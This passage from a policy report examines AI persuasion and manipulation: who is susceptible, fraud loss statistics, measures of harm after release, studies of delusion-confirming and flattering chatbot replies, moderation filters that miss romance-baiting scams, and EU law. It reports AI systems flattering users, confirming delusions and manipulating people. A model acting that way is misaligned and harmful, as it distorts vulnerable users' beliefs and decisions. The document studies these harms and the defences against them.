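Jones and colleagues gave participants the StP-II (susceptibility to persuasion) questionnaire, which estimates how easily someone can be influenced, and another that measures "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. People with a high need for cognition were best at resisting the AI. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Carrillo and colleagues also recorded need for cognition, personality and trust in language models before every session, so their data could show whether the same people remain susceptible from week to week.

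People can become more resistant than their answers to such questionnaires suggest. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), about 15 minutes of training made people less susceptible to AI persuasion in realistic scenarios. During the training, they played the part of a language model learning its job. Their self-rated AI knowledge and trust in AI did not explain the improvement. The paper acknowledges that such training could also make people resist good advice, such as to exercise more.

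The paper also warns against using AI systems as stand-ins for vulnerable people. The simulated targets in MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which one model tries to get money out of another, may be easier to persuade than real people.

Loneliness and a strong need for attachment may matter more than enjoying hard thinking when the influence comes through a relationship. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who tended to become strongly attached to others were lonelier after four weeks, and people who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. In the Replika trial, participants who wanted social connection were more likely to see the chatbot as human-like, and those who did reported larger effects on their interactions with other people. These are correlations within each trial, and neither trial tested deliberate exploitation.

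### Who loses more

Official fraud figures mix how easily people are influenced with how much they have to lose. According to Security Point Break (2026), Americans aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025 and reported losses of $7.748 billion. AARP's *New FBI Report* puts the losses of people in their thirties and forties at $4.6 billion.

*FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report* gives a total of 1,008,597 complaints to the centre. People aged 60 and over filed about 20% of them but suffered 37% of the $20.9 billion in losses. They lost an average of $38,500, compared with about $16,300 for all other complainants, including those who gave no age. More than 12,400 people aged 60 and over lost over $100,000 each.

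The older group's share was larger in frauds that depend on winning the victim's trust. The table combines the figures HousingWire reported for older victims with the FBI's totals for all ages.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Loss, aged 60 and over | Loss, all ages | Older victims' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $3.52 billion | $8.65 billion | 41% |
| Technical or customer support fraud | $1.04 billion | $2.13 billion | 49% |
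| Confidence and romance fraud | $584 million | $929 million | 63% |
| All internet crime | $7.75 billion | $20.9 billion | 37% |

These numbers don't show that older people are easier to deceive. Roughly a quarter of Americans are 60 or over, so a fifth of complaints is no more than their share of the population. They may lose more because they have more savings, because criminals target them for those savings, or because they hold on to a false belief for longer. They may also be less likely than younger people to report fraud, in which case the complaints would understate how often it happens to them.

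The group that is easier to persuade may not be the group that loses more money. Suppose a gang contacts 1,000 people in their thirties and 1,000 in their seventies. It persuades 20 of the younger people, who lose $5,000 each, and 10 of the older people, who lose $40,000 each. The younger group is twice as easy to persuade, but it loses $100,000 in total, while the older group loses $400,000. The younger group would therefore look more vulnerable in a persuasion test, and the older group in a table of losses.

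Dollar figures may understate the harm to older victims. A 35-year-old who loses $40,000 has decades to earn it back, while a retired person may have to live on less for the rest of their life.

Losses reported by people aged 60 and over rose by 59% from 2024 to 2025, while their complaints rose by 37%. The average loss per complaint therefore grew by about 16%, and most of the increase in total losses came from the larger number of complaints. Criminals may have contacted more older people or persuaded a larger share of them, and older victims may have become more willing to report fraud, but we can't tell from complaints alone which of these happened.

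## Measuring manipulation after release

Separating the effects of better persuasion from those of wider contact requires data on both. Deployment-level measures try to provide this for AI systems by describing how people use a system after release and what happens to those people, whereas a test score describes what a model did under conditions an experimenter chose.

Before release, developers can't reproduce many of the conditions that matter. Businesses write the instructions for the chatbots they deploy, and models learn to prioritize those instructions over the customer's. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, third-party chatbots already run on more than 10,000 websites, many of them for customer service. A company can also add memory or notifications to an existing product, which may double the time people spend with it without changing the model or its test score.

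### Six measures and how they can mislead

| Measure | Definition | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of contact per user | Time a person spends talking with the system in a month | Start and end times of sessions, linked to accounts | The company that runs the chatbot |
| Unprompted messages per person | Messages the system sends before the person has written, or after they have stopped replying | Delivery records that show who wrote first | App companies, messaging platforms, phone networks |
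| Use of stored personal details | Share of replies that draw on a profile or on earlier conversations | Records of what the system looked up for each reply | The developer or the business that deploys the model |
| Share of exposure falling on vulnerable users | Vulnerable users' hours divided by all users' hours | Hours per user and some marker of vulnerability | The chatbot company for signs in chats, banks and health services for most others |
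| Rate of costly actions | People per 1,000 users who do something seriously damaging after contact, such as sending away their savings | Payments, complaints or follow-up surveys | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and police |
| Concentration of harm | Share of all losses that fall on the worst-affected 1% of users | Losses for each person | Banks and fraud agencies, and only for the losses they see |

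Counting hours of contact does not distinguish a programmer's working day from a night spent talking to an AI companion. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, which OpenAI and MIT researchers analysed alongside the trial by Fang and colleagues. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Distress may also lead to heavy use, so long hours are more useful for deciding where to look for harm than for measuring it.

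A count of unprompted messages would include harmless ones, such as reminders to take medicine, and would miss most of a romance-baiting scam, in which one "wrong number" text may be the only message the victim did not invite. The count is most useful for the first stage of fraud and for companion apps that message people who have stopped using them.

Measuring the use of stored details has a similar problem, because a remembered nut allergy counts the same as a fear of being abandoned. A scam worker can also keep notes on a victim elsewhere and paste them into the chat, and the system's records would then show no stored details. Personal profiles added little to persuasion in the experiments, so a high figure is weak evidence of danger unless the details concern someone's weaknesses.

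The share of exposure that falls on vulnerable users depends largely on who counts as vulnerable. If 2% of users are in crisis and talk for five hours a month, while everyone else talks for half an hour, the 2% account for 17% of all contact. A company that counted only users who mention suicide would report a much smaller share than one that also counted the recently bereaved. A good crisis service would have a very high share because it reaches the people it is meant to help.

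The rate of actions that lead to a loss is the closest measure of harm, but it needs a comparison group because some people would have taken those actions anyway. The loss may also come to light months later. Some of these actions are good decisions, such as leaving a violent partner, even though the person may lose a home and most of their money.

The share of harm suffered by the worst-affected 1% of users means little without the total amount of harm. If a system harms only 0.5% of its users, that share is 100%, whether the system harmed ten people or ten thousand. The share also falls when a system starts to harm everyone else, so a lower share could reflect more harm in total.

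### A strong model with few users and a weak one with many

Suppose one company offers a financial adviser built on a very persuasive model, and another offers a companion app built on a model a third as persuasive. With either product, an hour of use is ten times as likely to lead to a harmful payment if the user is vulnerable. These figures are invented.

| | Adviser (stronger model) | Companion (weaker model) |
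|---|---|---|
| Users | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hours of contact per user per month | 1 | 5 |
| Share of hours with vulnerable users | 2% | 20% |
| Harmful payments per 10,000 hours, vulnerable users | 30 | 10 |
| Harmful payments per 10,000 hours, other users | 3 | 1 |
| Harmful payments per month | about 18 | 1,400 |
| Harmful payments per 1,000 users per month | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Share of harmful payments made by vulnerable users | 17% | 71% |

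The companion causes about 79 times as many harmful payments as the adviser. It has a third of the skill but 100 times as many hours of contact, and its mix of users makes each hour about 2.4 times as risky. Even per user, it does four times as much harm.

The calculation assumes that every hour carries the same risk, which is doubtful given how little eight weeks of quiet persuasion achieved in Kalla's experiment. If only each user's first hour carried any risk, and vulnerable people still accounted for 20% of those hours, the companion would cause 280 harmful payments a month, still about 16 times as many as the adviser.

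If the companion's maker switched to the adviser's model, harmful payments would rise from 1,400 to 4,200 a month. Making the adviser three times as persuasive would add only about 35 a month. Persuasiveness matters most in products that already have high exposure, so a developer that knows only the test score can't tell which upgrade needs more caution.

### What developers have found in real conversations

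OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress or emotional reliance in a given week. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at over 800 million people a week, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

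These figures describe the users' condition, not ChatGPT's effect on them. Many users were probably distressed before they opened the app, and OpenAI offers no comparison with similar people who do not use ChatGPT.

The estimates are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million have a worrying attachment, and that a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) finds 900 of them. If it wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else, it adds 999 people. The company would then report 0.19% instead of the true 0.1%, and more than half of the people flagged would not have such an attachment. The clinicians who rated the model's replies for OpenAI also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

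A developer could get better evidence by giving a new feature, such as memory, to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves. Because the outcomes are rare, the groups must be very large. The developer would need about 1.1 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attachment from 0.15% to 0.165% of users. Few organisations apart from the largest developers could run such a test.

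Sharma and colleagues studied conversations instead of users. They checked 1.5 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgments or lead to actions that did not fit the user's values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale because "moderate" and "severe" count as a match.

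Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* reports a severe potential for distorting users' view of reality in 0.076% of conversations with Claude, or about 1 in 1,300. In such cases Claude might confirm a user's belief that relatives and government agents were conspiring against them. Severe potential for distorting users' value judgments or actions was rarer, at about 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000 conversations respectively.

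Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that people had acted on the influence, which is the closest these studies come to measuring how often people took harmful actions. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and, in some cases, ended relationships or lost money because of it. In another 0.018%, they had taken an action that did not reflect their values. Many of them had sent a message that Claude drafted and later regretted it. The researchers consider these rates a lower bound because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

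Risk varied by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. Such potential was also more common when users were vulnerable, attached to Claude or treated it as an authority.

The study measures a wider class of harmful influence than manipulation alone. Anthropic says users were not passively manipulated, because most of them asked for the verdict or the script and accepted it with little resistance. Flattery that confirms a delusion still bypasses a person's reasoning, even if the model has no goal of its own, but a script for a difficult message may involve no manipulation.

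It also found that user satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Approval fell below the usual rate when users appeared to have acted against their values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that relied only on ratings would therefore mistake the most successful deceptions for good service.

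Anthropic's rates per conversation can't be compared directly with OpenAI's rates per user. Suppose people have ten conversations a week on average and 1 in 1,300 conversations is severe. If each severe conversation involves a different person, 0.77% of users are affected that week. If the affected people have ten severe conversations each, the figure is 0.077%. Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so their study can't measure persistence or show whether harm is spread across many users or concentrated in a few.

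In a user study, *Safety Nudges* (2026) found that risk was heavily concentrated in a small share of conversations. Problems were about equally frequent across the main uses of chatbots but differed in kind, which a single overall rate would hide. Possible false information made up 44.7% of the flagged messages when people were looking for facts, while the most characteristic problem when people talked about themselves was that the chatbot presented itself as human-like.

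Harm can also reach people who never use the system. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that when people saw other users' responses, the users whom a model had initially influenced more strongly also had more influence on others. The paper proposes measuring individual, lasting and social effects in addition to testing the model itself. If its finding holds outside the experiment, counting only affected users would understate the total harm.

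### Why message filters miss romance-baiting

Fraud hardly appears in these studies. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so their figures would not include even a scammer they recognised. Companies rely partly on automatic filters to find harmful conversations. Gressel and colleagues tested three: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective.

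The researchers could not ethically send victims' real messages to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and included the first contact and the trust-building but not the theft. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues. The filters examined each message separately, and one flagged message was enough to flag the whole dialogue.

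None of the tools correctly flagged any of the dialogues. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of them, but always mistakenly, such as when it classed a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard flagged 97.6% of a separate set of tax scams, which used threats and urgent demands. The other two tools, which mainly detect toxic language, flagged none of the scams.

Long conversations also produce more false alarms when a filter judges one message at a time. Each dialogue had about 280 messages, so OpenAI's result implies that the tool wrongly flagged fewer than one message in a thousand, if the errors were independent. At that rate, a conversation ten times as long would have about an 88% chance of at least one false alarm.

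Gressel and colleagues propose that models judge whole conversations instead, looking for patterns such as rapidly growing intimacy followed by a turn to money. This makes sense because no single message contains the pattern, but they did not test such a detector. Gangs also often pass the victim to a different worker before they bring up the investment, so a developer whose model only translated the early messages would never see the turn to money. Software on the victim's own phone could have access to more of the conversation.

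They also suggest that users give their chat partners tasks that people do better than AI, such as certain counting problems. That could expose a fully automated scammer, but a trafficked worker who copies replies from ChatGPT would pass.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where its safeguards need strengthening, and Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy. A model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious risk. In difficult tests that spread the signs over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI says it may extend the method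 to biology or cybersecurity, but does not mention fraud or manipulation.

### What European law counts

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation, and the ban depends on what happens to people, regardless of how many users the system has. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

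These conditions must all be met, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban applies to companies that provide AI systems and to those that deploy them. To prove a breach, a regulator would probably need the conversation from one company and evidence of the loss from another.

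An amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), by the law firm Abreu Advogados, says these bans have applied since 2 December. The Act's ban on manipulation still applies only under strict conditions. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a guide to the amended law, says that calling it a ban on "manipulative AI" makes it sound much broader than it is.

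The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, according to Akbulut and colleagues. They used a broader definition in their own tests, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm, so developers testing a model before release can only estimate whether it would cause the kind of harm that the Act and the Code describe.

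Elsewhere the Act does take the number of users into account. It places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission can add models to that group if their impact matches that of the most advanced ones. *Annex XIII* lists seven criteria for doing so. Five concern the model, such as its size, training and test results. The other two are its reach among businesses and its number of registered end-users. The law presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to a model, but it sets no figure for end-users. A weaker model with a very large audience could therefore qualify, which is close to what the critics want. The list does not include hours of contact or the users' vulnerability.

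The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, has a simpler threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT had passed it. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, elections and users' mental well-being.

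The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web, and called it a "hybrid service" (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). ChatGPT's official figure of 159.1 million EU users counts only those who use search (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). It is unclear how far the new duties cover ordinary chat, where most long and personal conversations presumably take place. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

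A threshold based on the number of users can miss products with very persistent contact. Two million people who talk with an AI companion for an hour a day produce 60 million hours of contact a month. A search service with 45 million users who each use it for ten minutes a month produces 7.5 million hours. The companion has eight times as much contact but is far below the threshold, and if it does not search the web, it may not count as a search engine.

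Under the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from a designated service to study the risks it creates, and other researchers have a right to its publicly accessible data. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using this access to investigate Google's AI summaries. Researchers could ask OpenAI for figures on hours of contact and how they are spread across users, although a dispute over whether the Act covers chat could delay their requests.

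### Objections and possible replies

Many deployment-level measures come too late to protect the first victims. Developers can count hours of contact and unprompted messages within days, but losses may take months to appear. They can limit the damage by releasing a system in stages, for example to 10,000 people and then to 100,000, and continuing only if the measures look acceptable.

A small first stage of a release can miss a harm that would be serious later. If none of 10,000 users suffers the harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is still about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would affect 30,000 of 100 million users. A two-week stage would also miss any harm that takes three months of contact to develop. Each stage therefore justifies only a limited expansion, and testing before release is still necessary for harms that are unacceptable even once.

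Privacy is a harder problem because the most informative measures require the most intrusive data. To calculate how much contact is with vulnerable people, a company must infer from private conversations who is ill, lonely or grieving. Sharma and colleagues avoided reading individual chats by using software to group and summarise them, but this meant they could not follow users over time. One alternative is to pay volunteers to share their chat histories and answer questions about their finances and health for a year. The volunteers would know what they had agreed to, but the sample would be much smaller and would probably miss people who are hiding a relationship with a chatbot.

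Once a model's weights are public, its developer receives no usage records from people who run it on their own computers and can no longer release it in stages. Fraud gangs also spread their work across several companies' services. The AI developer may see a translation request, the messaging platform a conversation and the bank a payment, none of which looks like a crime by itself.

Measuring the messages that reach victims and the money that leaves their accounts would help, because a scam needs both, whichever model the gang uses. Companies can also share leads, as WhatsApp did with OpenAI in the Poipet case. But OpenAI reports that large scam centres often restart after a ban and change their behaviour to avoid detection. One centre asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, apparently because readers associate them with AI.

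Finally, safeguards based on exposure may restrict people who use a chatbot heavily without coming to harm. For example, a two-hour daily limit for all users would mostly affect programmers. Filters for manipulative relationships have a similar problem. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) warns that its filter treats secrecy, pressure to be exclusive and rapid intimacy as warning signs, although some cultures consider them normal or even protective. The filter could therefore block harmless conversations much more often for some groups than others.

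The better approach is to tighten safeguards gradually and require more evidence for more intrusive ones. If the only sign is long sessions, the system might suggest a break, as ChatGPT already does. If a user also shows signs of crisis or plans to send money to someone they have never met, the system could explain the risk and encourage them to talk to a person they trust. Since more than half of the people flagged may be fine, as in the classifier example, the first response should do little harm if the flag is wrong.

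Companies could face stricter requirements as people spend more hours with their products. A company might have to report a product's hours of contact once they pass a million a month, and undergo an independent audit at a hundred million. Counting hours instead of users would cover a small companion app whose users spend many hours on it, even if its model scored poorly on every persuasion test.
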